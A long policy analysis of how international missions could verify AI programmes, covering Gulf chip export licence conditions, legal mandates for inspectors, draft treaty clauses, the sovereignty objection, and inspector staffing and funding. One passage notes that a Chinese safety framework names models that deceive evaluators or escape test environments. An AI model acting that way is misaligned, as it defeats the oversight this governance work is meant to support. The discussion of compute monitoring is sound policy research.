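The data centre's operator and its suppliers do most of the routine oversight. Under the November rule, an exporter must obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the data centre will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. This gives a supplier a reason to question the data centre closely, but its interest in making the sale also gives it a reason to accept the answers.

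BIS keeps an Export Control Officer presence in the UAE and works with Emirati authorities to monitor trade in sensitive US goods. Such officers visit buyers to confirm that equipment has arrived, is at the documented location, and is being used as declared. A visit can reveal that a rack of servers is missing, but it is much less likely to reveal that an approved user has been running jobs for somebody else, because detecting that requires access to account records and workload logs.

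Shaheen III, the supercomputer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, includes 2,800 Nvidia GH200 chips. The manufacturer, HPE, transferred ownership of the chips to KAUST in October 2025 under BIS licence conditions, according to KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East's most powerful supercomputer* (2025). KAUST's *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024) already required organisations and individuals to apply for access to an older part of the machine and imposed US restrictions on its use.

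A KAUST job advertisement on the recruitment site Tanqeeb describes the daily work. The new employee would join the export compliance team in the general counsel's office, screen Shaheen III's users and administrators against government lists and the licence conditions, and review research proposals. The controls also cover smaller purchases. Under KAUST's *GPU/Export-Controlled Component Procurement Procedure*, even a student who wants a powerful graphics processor needs internal approval.

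These employees can stop a suspicious application before the applicant reaches the machine, which an annual inspection could not do. But they work for the university whose access to chips depends on a clean record, so an outside firm is also involved. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) discloses that the consultancy is the Commerce-approved "Third-Party Security Consultant" for the newer part of Shaheen III. The paper recommends a larger role for such consultants, a recommendation in which the firm acknowledges a commercial interest. It also recommends serial-number inventories, staff screening and continuous monitoring, but KAUST's licence may not require all of them.

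Alvarez & Marsal is more convincing about the unsolved problems, because a company that sells verification has less reason to exaggerate the limits of verification. It concedes that end use can be only partly checked at scale. An operator can inspect customers' inputs and outputs, but this exposes confidential data. It can measure the workload without reading the content, but methods for inferring the work's purpose from these measurements are still immature. An approved customer may also serve customers of its own, whom the operator does not see.

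G42 relies on its own system, the Regulated Technology Environment, which it described in a press release carried by Medianet (2025) as a compliance framework approved under Commerce and BIS guidelines. During the licence talks, an unnamed person told Semafor (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*) that the company had "gold-standard" measures to prevent diversion to China. Some people now at Alvarez & Marsal helped design the system while working for another firm. The system may well be good, but a foreign government would want it assessed by people who did not help build it and have no stake in whether it passes.

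### Foreign companies as operators

A supplier can depend less on the host's staff if companies from its own country run the data centres. The first US licences for the UAE covered only chips that American companies would operate, and G42 received none, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. A cloud operator creates the customer accounts, schedules the jobs and keeps the logs, so it has a more complete view than an inspector would get in a week. It can also suspend a customer within minutes, which makes its control closer to co-signature than to monitoring.

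In a dataset of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) found that American companies operated 48 per cent, weighted by investment (*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*). This is a first estimate from public data, and investment is only a rough proxy for computing capacity. Even so, it suggests that Washington could regulate a great deal of equipment abroad through the companies that run it. A state can therefore host a large data centre without controlling who uses it.

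An American operator might hold years of records on a host's AI work, which could make it very useful to an international mission. But the operator would answer to its customers and to the US government, and it might refuse to show the mission anything without permission from both. A host that distrusted the US government would also have reason to run its most sensitive work elsewhere.

Ownership can serve a similar purpose. In 2024 Microsoft said it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Around that time G42 promised US lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and divest from Chinese companies, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by The Edge Singapore. Emirati officials have since indicated that G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American owners. If it does, US officials will be able to supervise the parent company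 under US law, without relying on conditions attached to a sale.

### Diversion and safety are different questions

The Gulf arrangements are meant to keep American chips, and the use of them, away from people the US government wants to exclude, rather than to check whether a host is developing AI safely. BIS (2026) said the November rule was meant to stop the use of data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

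If G42 trained a model that could break into hospital networks, an inspector looking for diversion might find nothing wrong, provided every user had approval and no chip left the building. Yet a Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s to forecast the weather would exceed the threshold, however harmless its work. The rule has a narrow exemption for computing used solely for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers.

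G42's 35,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than three months, even at a low speed for chips of that generation. The publicly announced conditions cover security and reporting but do not limit the size of a training run. The July rule went further by letting the UAE's armed forces obtain chips without a licence, although military AI is among the work that other governments would most want to examine.

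Export licence conditions overlap somewhat with safety oversight. Rules against weapons-related uses bear on safety, and a mission could use the chip inventories, user lists and workload logs that an operator keeps for BIS. Counting chips is also a necessary step towards verifying a limit on compute. But to judge safety, the mission would have to test the models and study how the developer handles the results, and a licence designed to prevent diversion gives it no obvious right to do either.

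### Where the bargain breaks down

This method works least well with the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, because a host that has its own chips can refuse oversight. No foreign supplier could impose comparable conditions on the United States, whose companies design the leading chips. China still wants American chips, but it also has a domestic supplier, Huawei.

American leverage may also weaken in the Gulf. Alvarez & Marsal note that Huawei extended its AI cloud service to nine more countries in April 2026, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, though the firm favours more American exports and so has reason to emphasise the competition. Huawei's service may not match the performance of the latest Nvidia chips, but it could still help a host negotiate. If American conditions become burdensome enough, a host might accept slower chips for the work it most wants to keep private.

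Conditions can also serve the supplier's business. The Commerce Department said its approvals for G42 and Humain would promote "continued American AI dominance". Semafor reported that the first UAE licences, for American companies only, followed an Emirati agreement to make reciprocal investments in the United States. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted US-headquartered recipients if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A local cloud company that competes with Microsoft could reasonably see the exemption as protection for Microsoft.

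One legitimate reason to favour American companies is that US authorities can demand their records and punish them more easily, but outsiders cannot tell how much weight this reason had. Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser who controls G42, and others agreed to invest $500 million in a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. Democrats called this a major conflict of interest, but the White House has denied any conflict. Whether or not there was one, a third government would be unwise to treat a US decision to trust G42 as a neutral technical finding. A supplier may overlook a breach if it profits from the sale, or exaggerate one if it wants to help its own companies.

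Defenders of these bargains reply that the host agreed to the terms and got something valuable. The UAE lobbied for American chips for years. KAUST obtained the most powerful supercomputer in the Middle East, ranked 18th in the world in November 2025, and its staff gained experience in managing access to it. On this view, the host accepts the conditions in return for the benefit, as a borrower accepts interest on a loan. The argument is fairly strong for a wealthy state that knows the terms and does not need the deal urgently. It is weaker for Austria in 1922, which faced financial collapse, and for Liberia in 2005, where an unelected transitional government signed the agreement a month before an election and left its successor to carry it out.

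Even freely given consent covers only what the host agreed to and the party it agreed with. The UAE and KAUST accepted American conditions on American chips. A mission acting for other governments would need the host's consent to that mission, given by treaty or in a separate agreement.

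## Consent, legal mandate and the sovereignty objection

A state may not exercise its authority on another state's territory without permission. Foreign experts who enter a laboratory, read its logs and question its engineers therefore need a legal basis, which can be the host's invitation, a bilateral agreement, a multilateral treaty, or a binding decision of the UN Security Council. The legal basis determines who can change the mission's powers after the experts start work.

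### Four legal routes into a programme

An invitation can be as simple as a letter from a minister. The host can widen the task with a second letter, and can narrow or end it whenever it likes. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that the Democratic Republic of the Congo could withdraw its consent to the presence of Ugandan troops on its territory without any particular formality. A team of AI experts is unlikely to have a firmer right to stay than those troops did.

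A bilateral agreement gives each side rights that the other cannot change alone. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 let the United States and the Soviet Union station inspectors beside each other's missile plants. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty Americans watched the gate of a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The arrangement lasted thirteen years, partly because each government wanted its own inspectors treated well. Either could still leave the treaty on six months' notice, and the United States left in 2019.

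The United States and China have no comparable arrangement for AI. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats their new dialogue and incident channel as voluntary confidence-building measures, so either government could end them by withdrawing. Kyle Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

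Multilateral treaties often leave inspection to an organisation that no single host controls. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. A host cannot reduce their powers alone, but widening them is also very difficult because a single negative vote defeats an amendment. A party can leave the CWC on 90 days' notice, which ends the inspectors' rights only in that country. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The IAEA then needed a new legal instrument, the Additional Protocol of 1997, to look for undeclared work elsewhere, and each state decides whether to accept it.

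Only the Security Council can send a mission without the host's consent. In April 1991 its Resolution 687 required Iraq to admit inspectors to the sites it declared and to any others the inspectors designated. Iraq obstructed them, but only the Council could change their mandate. The Council replaced the mission in 1999 and closed its successor in 2007. Any of the five permanent members can veto a mission, even when it is the proposed host. The Council therefore cannot impose one on the American or Chinese programmes, and probably cannot impose one on those of their close partners. If a mandate has no end date, a permanent member can also veto its termination and so keep it in force against the wishes of everyone else.

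### The clauses of a mandate

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains an unusually complete draft mandate. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt progress towards AI that far surpasses humans. The draft is useful even to readers who reject that aim, because it proposes definite answers to questions that most proposals leave open.

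| Clause | What it must settle | Provision in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Claims covered | Which statements the mission checks | No training run above 10²⁴ operations; none above 10²² without approval |
| Sites | Where the mission may go, and who can add a site | Every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips |
| Notice | How long the host has before it must open the door | 24 hours for a challenge inspection |
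| Copying | What leaves the site, and who keeps it | Inspectors take no data away, but the treaty's technical body can demand checkpoints |
| Interviews | Whom the mission may question, and who listens | American and Chinese officials interview researchers; the home state may watch |
| Immunities | Who is safe from arrest, lawsuits and dismissal | Protection for whistleblowers and their families |
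| Disputes | Who decides, and how fast | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, clarification in five days, then a ruling by the Executive Council |
| Duration | When the mission ends, and who can end it early | Unlimited, with 12 months' notice to withdraw |

The first clause matters most, because a mission without a defined claim cannot verify anything. For the compute limit used as an example earlier, it might read:

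> The Mission shall determine whether this declaration is true: "During 2027 nobody working for the Programme, in the Host State or abroad, trained any model beyond a total of 10²⁶ operations, counting all earlier and later training of that model." The Mission may examine any site, record or person in the Host State that it needs for this purpose. It shall report to all Parties whether the evidence confirms the declaration, contradicts it, or does not settle it.

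The word "earlier" prevents a laboratory from staying under the limit by splitting a run across two calendar years. The declaration covers work abroad, but the mission may examine only sites inside the host country, because the host cannot consent on behalf of another country. If the programme rents a data centre in Malaysia, the mission also needs Malaysia's permission to examine it. The third possible finding, that the evidence is inconclusive, protects the experts from pressure to call an incomplete check a success.

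Notice periods from older treaties don't transfer well to AI. Moving a hall of servers takes days, but an operator can stop a training run in seconds and delete its logs in minutes. The MIRI draft allows officials to watch the site during the 24-hour notice period and search people and vehicles as they leave, which would catch someone removing chips but not someone deleting files. A mandate should therefore oblige the host to preserve its records from the moment it receives the request.

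A 1946 convention gives experts on UN missions immunity from arrest, seizure of their baggage, and legal action over what they say or write in their work. A team sent by one government to another has no such immunity unless the two states explicitly provide it.

### Barriers in the host's own law

A government can sign a mandate that its domestic law does not allow it to carry out. Under the law of treaties, a state may not use its own legislation as an excuse for breaking a treaty. This makes the state answerable to the other parties, but it gives little protection to an engineer convicted by a local court of revealing secrets to an inspector.

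Domestic legislation can also narrow a treaty. The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. It also prohibits inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad, and officials may need a warrant if an owner refuses entry. A similar law for AI might stop a mission from having a model checkpoint tested outside the country.

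State secrecy is the most obvious barrier. In the United States, some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private company, and Scher and colleagues cite this rule as a precedent for restricting AI research. A host country that applied such a rule to AI could block a mission as soon as it asked to see an important document. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in the country to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval. A treaty inspectorate might not count as either kind of body, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that interpretation.

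US law can treat showing controlled technical data to a foreigner as an export, even if both people are in the same room in California. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreigners access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own employees, according to Mint's *Anthropic 'abruptly' disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule for Mythos 5. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department had lifted the controls by 1 July.

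The order is no longer in force, but the legal theory behind it survives. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the department had not previously claimed export jurisdiction over a model itself, or treated access to one as an export. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such an order can also apply to foreigners who use a model through other software. While the order was in force, a foreign expert would presumably have needed a licence to enter test questions into a covered model, even at Anthropic's own offices.

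The government could remove this barrier fairly easily. American export regulations already contain an exception for international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Commerce Department could write a similar one for an AI mission. Without such an exception, the department could decide, licence by licence, which experts saw which models.

When AI developers are privately owned, a government's agreement to inspections does not by itself give inspectors access to company files. In the United States, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches extends to businesses, and a developer could claim compensation if an inspection destroyed the value of its trade secrets. The host government therefore needs a statute requiring companies to admit the mission, and probably a promise to compensate them if secrets leak.

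### What Washington and Beijing can make developers disclose

The order to Anthropic showed that the US government could cut off access to a model within hours, but it has much less power to make a developer explain one. No federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin write in a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. They add that the accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to finding and fixing safety problems but does not require them to notify a regulator.

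Testing is also voluntary. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others by agreement and cannot block a release, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to models before release, to evaluate them against a classified benchmark. A foreign mission might therefore be able to learn that a model had passed, but not what the test was.

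The US federal government previously had more power over AI developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make them report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some states have filled part of the gap. California, for example, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but a foreign mission's agreement would be with the federal government.

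China's interim rules for generative AI let regulators inspect a provider's training data, the labels people added to it, and its algorithms. Some services must also pass a security assessment before launch. But these duties apply only when a provider offers a service to the public in mainland China, the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. They may not cover a model that a laboratory uses only internally, and publishing a model's weights may not by itself count as offering a service. China's newest safety framework mentions models that deceive evaluators or escape from test environments, but it is guidance and gives outside evaluators no right to follow a training run.

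Legal power and technical skill are also held by different institutions. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both countries. In China, the cyberspace regulator can demand information, but many of the people best able to interpret it work in research institutes. Lee and Hedlin note that these institutes cannot require access to a company's best models or internal logs.

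A mission in China could therefore ask the regulator to use its existing powers, at least for public services. In the United States, it would depend largely on what the companies chose to provide. These rules do not give reliable access to military models in either country.

### The EU's power to evaluate foreign models

The European Union obtains access to foreign companies' models without asking their home governments. Its AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and it gives the developer additional duties.

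The European Commission first requests documents from the developer. If these do not show whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including access to the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses access up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

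On paper, the European rules allow real verification. A Danish computer scientist working for the European Commission could test an American company's claims about its own model, and the US government would have no formal say in the appointment. The company accepted the rules by selling in Europe, much as Gulf data centres accepted American conditions to buy chips.

However, this power covers only models on the European market, so a developer can avoid it by keeping its most capable model out of Europe. The Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and it generally does not cover research before a model reaches the market. Its provisions on evaluating models contain nothing about entering a data centre. If the US government again barred foreigners from a model, an American company that received an EU request might also be unable to obey both laws.

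### Three proposed inspectorates

The MIRI draft would create the most powerful of the proposed inspectorates. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve in writing every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and larger runs would generally be illegal. The treaty's technical body could order a run paused. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would sit above that body.

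The Council would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own suspected sites. Under the CWC, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it. The veto would matter most at undeclared data centres, which challenge inspections are meant to check and where Scher and colleagues rely on whistleblowers and each side's intelligence services. It would do less harm at declared data centres, where the draft provides for continuous monitoring anyway.

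To avoid this veto, Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, propose a new organisation with three layers. A monitoring network would gather data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use. Inspectors would visit the most important facilities routinely, and others when the data looked odd or a member state asked. Finally, certain anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because states have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful patron. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the CWC.

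Each state would give legal consent once, when it joined, and could not block a particular visit afterwards. Disputes would then shift to what should trigger a visit. A jump in electricity use might mean a secret training run or a new aluminium smelter, and someone has to decide how large a jump justifies a visit. The Uppsala proposal leaves that threshold for later.

Its evidence comes from a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Bilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution in 4.9 per cent of cases, and multilateral treaties in 47.4 per cent. These figures are a good guide to what governments have been willing to sign, but they do not show which inspectors caught more cheating. The analysis also came out of a two-day research event.

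Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes instead that national regulators check developers, while an International AI Agency harmonises and monitors the national systems. Like the IAEA, the agency would have a dual mandate: to spread the benefits of the technology, and to develop safeguards and monitor compliance. Trial inspections of data centres would be the last step in its development, after joint evaluations and agreed standards. States without a certified system could not import advanced chips.

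This approach requires the least of a host country at first and fits most easily with existing law. But it also depends most on the host's regulator, and the IAEA's review of Japan showed that foreign experts can misjudge a national regulator. Threatening to withhold chips would also do little to persuade the United States or China to join.

### The sovereignty objection

Michael Kratsios's warning about global governance echoes an old objection, whose premises are roughly these:

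1. Control of strategic technology is a core power of the state.
2. Inspection transfers part of that power to outsiders.
3. The state cannot undo the transfer.

The objector concludes that a state should refuse inspection. That follows only if we also assume that nothing the state could get in return would be worth the loss. But the premises deserve an answer first.

The first premise is largely true, but it supports less than the objector needs. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice heard a case about Germany's refusal to let a ship through the Kiel Canal, despite a treaty that kept the canal open. The Court held that the right to make such commitments is an attribute of sovereignty. A state that controls its AI programme can likewise use that control to make an agreement about it. Some governments also have less control than the premise implies. The US government does not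 have the power to compel disclosure from its own companies, so it would hardly be losing that power to foreign inspectors.

The second premise holds for supervision, which transfers power away from the host, but mostly fails for verification. A verification mission that reads logs and reports what it finds leaves the host as free as before to start a training run and face the consequences. Under the supervision proposed in the MIRI draft, a Brazilian or French laboratory could not start a run above 10²² operations without American and Chinese signatures. The United States and China, as the two Council members, could also amend the treaty without Brazil's or France's agreement.

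An objector can reply that knowledge also gives foreign states power, because an inspector who counts the chips in a military data centre tells a rival how strong the host is. The UN mission in Iraq supports this objection. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the mission to listen to Iraqi security communications.

The third premise is usually false legally, since most arms control treaties allow states to withdraw. The MIRI draft comes close to making it true. A state that withdrew would have to give up or disable all its large chip clusters, and it would remain exposed to sabotage or military strikes if others believed it was pursuing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want leaving to be hard because a state that left with its chips could race ahead. They also mention, but do not adopt, a system of switches that would let the United States and China permanently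 shut down each other's clusters.

But even the most generous exit clause cannot restore secrecy once an inspector has copied a model's weights or learned a training method. This part of the third premise holds, and governments take it seriously. Asia Society observes that when Chinese researchers argue that assessing a model's safety requires access to it, Washington can easily read this as pressure to hand over American technology.

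The remaining objection is therefore mainly about secrets. It justifies strict limits on what inspectors see and take away, but justifies refusing them altogether only if the host gains too little in exchange. Two rivals that inspect each other each learn about the other's programme. A smaller state that must admit inspectors, but has no right to send any to the United States or China, has a much better reason to refuse.

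## Who selects and pays the experts

A government worried about its secrets will want to know who sends the inspectors and who pays them. Engineers on loan from a rival's defence ministry have a reason to retain information that falls outside their mandate. Payment can also create a conflict of interest, because an engineer whose next contract depends on the laboratory under examination has an incentive to overlook problems there.

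### Rival inspectors, international staff and private evaluators

Two states that agree to inspections usually send their own people, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at the missile plants. In the treaty database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues used, the parties used their own inspectors in 95 per cent of bilateral cases, while an institution supplied them in 47.4 per cent of multilateral ones. If each of the 99 compliance mechanisms is either bilateral or multilateral, the only whole numbers that fit these percentages are 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones. The case for institutional inspectors therefore rests on 18 multilateral examples, some of which probably come from the same treaty, since all 99 mechanisms come from only 33 treaties.

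The pattern still makes sense, because a single secretariat spares treaty members from all having to inspect one another. With mutual inspections, *n* members would form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so twenty states would need 190 sets of inspections and the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention would need 18,528. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) manages with about 100 inspectors, and the IAEA carries out some 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors, presumably because a permanent organisation can maintain cameras and sensors for decades.

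The advantage of national inspectors is that their own government believes them. If Chinese engineers reported that an American laboratory had kept its promise, Beijing would trust them more readily than strangers. But a third country such as Brazil would have to take one rival's word about the other, and might wonder what the two had agreed in private. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

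Private evaluators have the most recent experience of working inside leading AI companies. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI announced assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Such groups already know the software and can start within weeks, but they work under an agreement with the company they examine. If the company turns them away, no government is obliged to protest.

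### What went wrong with borrowed inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council sent to Iraq in 1991, had the authority of an international body but few inspectors of its own. Governments lent it weapons scientists, missile engineers and interpreters of aerial photographs, often for only a few months, and generally kept paying their salaries. This arrangement, called secondment, let the mission start quickly. Its first chemical weapons team reached Iraq in June 1991, about two months after the Council's resolution. Some of the experts had worked on similar weapons for their own countries, and no international agency had such people on standby.

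The governments with the most experts to lend, above all the United States and Britain, also had the strongest interest in Iraq. Many of the experts came from defence ministries and some from intelligence agencies, and they expected to return to those employers.

Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, and the newspaper reports of 1999 gave the accusation some substance. According to the reports, UNSCOM itself had listened to Iraqi communications from about 1996, using equipment and analysts from friendly governments, to learn how security units moved material ahead of inspections. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who helped run this operation, later described it publicly. The Washington Post also reported that American intelligence had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the mission's cameras, without telling UNSCOM.

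Nobody seriously disputes that UNSCOM listened to Iraqi communications, but governments and inspectors disagreed about the purpose of the separate American operation. American officials, mostly unnamed, confirmed much of the reporting, but the US government maintained that its help served disarmament. Richard Butler, who then chaired UNSCOM, denied letting any government use it for spying. The UN never published an inquiry that settled the matter. In 2002 Butler's predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, told Swedish radio that the United States and other governments had pressed the inspectors for information outside their mandate, including Saddam Hussein's movements. The same Iraqi security organisations protected the president and helped to conceal the weapons programmes, so even an honest search for weapons would have produced intelligence useful for an attack on him.

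Iraq refused to readmit UNSCOM after American and British air strikes in December 1998. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), hired its inspectors as UN employees and paid them itself. The UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, accepted intelligence from governments but told them to expect none in return. He also recruited from more countries than UNSCOM had and put new inspectors through a training course.

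An inspector on a UN contract can still phone a former colleague at a ministry, but the ministry no longer controls the inspector's salary. UNMOVIC gained this independence but lost some experience, because many of its recruits had never inspected an Iraqi site. An AI mission would be tempted, as UNSCOM was, to borrow experts from governments. Government testing institutes already employ people who could travel to a foreign data centre within a month, but the host country would see them, with some justification, as another state's officials.

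### When the host can refuse an inspector

Even an organisation that pays its own staff may not be free to choose which of them to send. The IAEA gives the host state each proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications. The host can refuse the person without giving a reason, or withdraw its acceptance later. Iran barred 38 inspectors in January 2007, shortly after the Security Council imposed sanctions on it. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several more. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said they made up about a third of its most experienced inspectors in Iran. The agency can complain to its board that refusals are obstructing its work, but it can't make a state accept a particular person.

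The Chemical Weapons Convention limits a host state's power to reject inspectors. Members see the list of inspectors in advance and have 30 days to object to a name. Once the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has announced an inspection, the host can no longer remove anyone from the team. For a challenge inspection, the organisation leaves out citizens of the accused state and citizens of the state that accused it.

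Iraq had no legal right to refuse UNSCOM's inspectors, but in November 1997 it expelled the Americans among them. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, withdrew nearly all the others so that Iraq could not choose its inspectors by nationality. About a week later, after Russian mediation, the Americans returned with the rest. The withdrawal worked because Iraq faced sanctions and the threat of force. A host that had invited an AI mission without such pressure might welcome a full withdrawal.

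OpenAI can also veto its assessors. From early December 2026, staff of Transluce, an American non-profit research laboratory, are to spend six weeks at the company examining its tests of model behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that OpenAI must first approve these staff, and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams "in many cases". The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the magazine's objection that the assessment doesn't look independent is reasonable.

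A host can legitimately screen experts for security risks and conflicts of interest, since it shouldn't have to admit an engineer who is about to join a competitor. But letting it refuse experts without giving reasons is dangerous. Suppose only eight of the 60 experts on a mission's list can reconstruct a training run from its logs. If the host refuses those eight, the mission is left with 52 competent people who can't do its main task. A mandate could prevent this by requiring reasons for refusals, capping their number and closing the list before the first visit.

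Rules about nationality would also hamper an AI mission more than they hamper the OPCW, because fewer countries have the necessary experts. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Dias argues that rich countries have done most of the work on assessing whether AI is trustworthy. She cites a study that places 75 per cent of the world's clusters of AI chips in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Engineers learn to run large clusters in the places that have them, so an inspectorate that barred American inspectors from China and Chinese inspectors from the United States would have to train many of its inspectors itself.

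### Pay, tenure and the next job

The mission would then have to keep its experts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who develop frontier models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The lowest engineering salary is nearly four times the highest inspector's. Forty engineers would cost the mission $20 million a year at $500,000 each, or $5.2 million at $130,000, though it might not be able to recruit any at the lower salary.

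Recruitment is somewhat easier than the comparison suggests. Many of a mission's staff would count chips, check accounts or interview people, and would not need to know how to build a leading model. Some engineers will also take a pay cut for work they think important. METR, which employs the kind of people a mission would want, offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", according to its *Careers* page. But company engineers often receive much of their pay in shares, which a non-profit or a UN agency cannot match.

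The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, which makes recruitment harder. Such limits open posts to more nationalities and stop officials from becoming entrenched, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame this one for a brain drain. Turnover would do less harm in AI, where they estimate that capabilities evolve in cycles of 6 to 24 months. An inspector who stayed for seven years would see three to fourteen such cycles, and their expertise might be out of date by the end.

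However, an inspector who must leave needs another job, and the most likely employers are the developers under inspection. Someone in the sixth year of a seven-year contract might soften a finding to protect their job prospects, even if nobody has offered a bribe.

AI companies could lend engineers to a mission and keep paying their salaries, much as governments lent scientists to UNSCOM. This would solve the pay problem but create a serious conflict of interest, because the engineers would return to a competitor of the laboratory they had examined and might own shares in that competitor. A mission could require them to sell the shares and wait a year before working on competing products. It would probably have to pay them for that year, which would cost $5 million for ten engineers at $500,000 each. Commercial assessors have begun to adopt milder versions of these rules. The protocols in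 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

Disclosure has to cover who owns the evaluator. Goodfire, which develops tools for examining what happens inside a model, is one of OpenAI's four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If the report is right, Goodfire deserves some credit for staying independent. But a company that might be sold has reason to stay on good terms with a likely buyer, whether or not it charges a fee. Zvi also thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, because the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

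### Dues, donations, fees and seized money

Member states usually fund international inspectorates through dues, set largely by the size of each state's economy. Because many states share the cost, a host can't defund the inspectors by withholding its own small share. Dues are also fairly predictable, though members often pay late, and the OPCW had to cut back its inspections in 2001 for lack of cash.

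Dues give inspectors much less protection from the largest payers. In 2002 the United States, which supplied more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget, accused its director-general, José Bustani, of mismanagement and reportedly threatened to withhold its contribution if he stayed. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Bustani believed that the United States objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the convention. In 2003 an international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful. An AI inspectorate would be even more exposed. On the UN's scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States pays 22 per cent and China 20 per cent, so an agency using it would get 42 per cent of its income from the two states it most needed to examine.

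Voluntary donations can start a mission before governments have agreed on a funding formula. The IAEA initially relied on them to monitor the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, at a cost of about €9 million a year. But donors tend to commit for a year or two at a time, while a promise about AI training might last ten years. Donors can also favour the inspections that interest them. A single donor would in practice control the mission, so it is safer to have many. With twenty, the mission could risk displeasing one.

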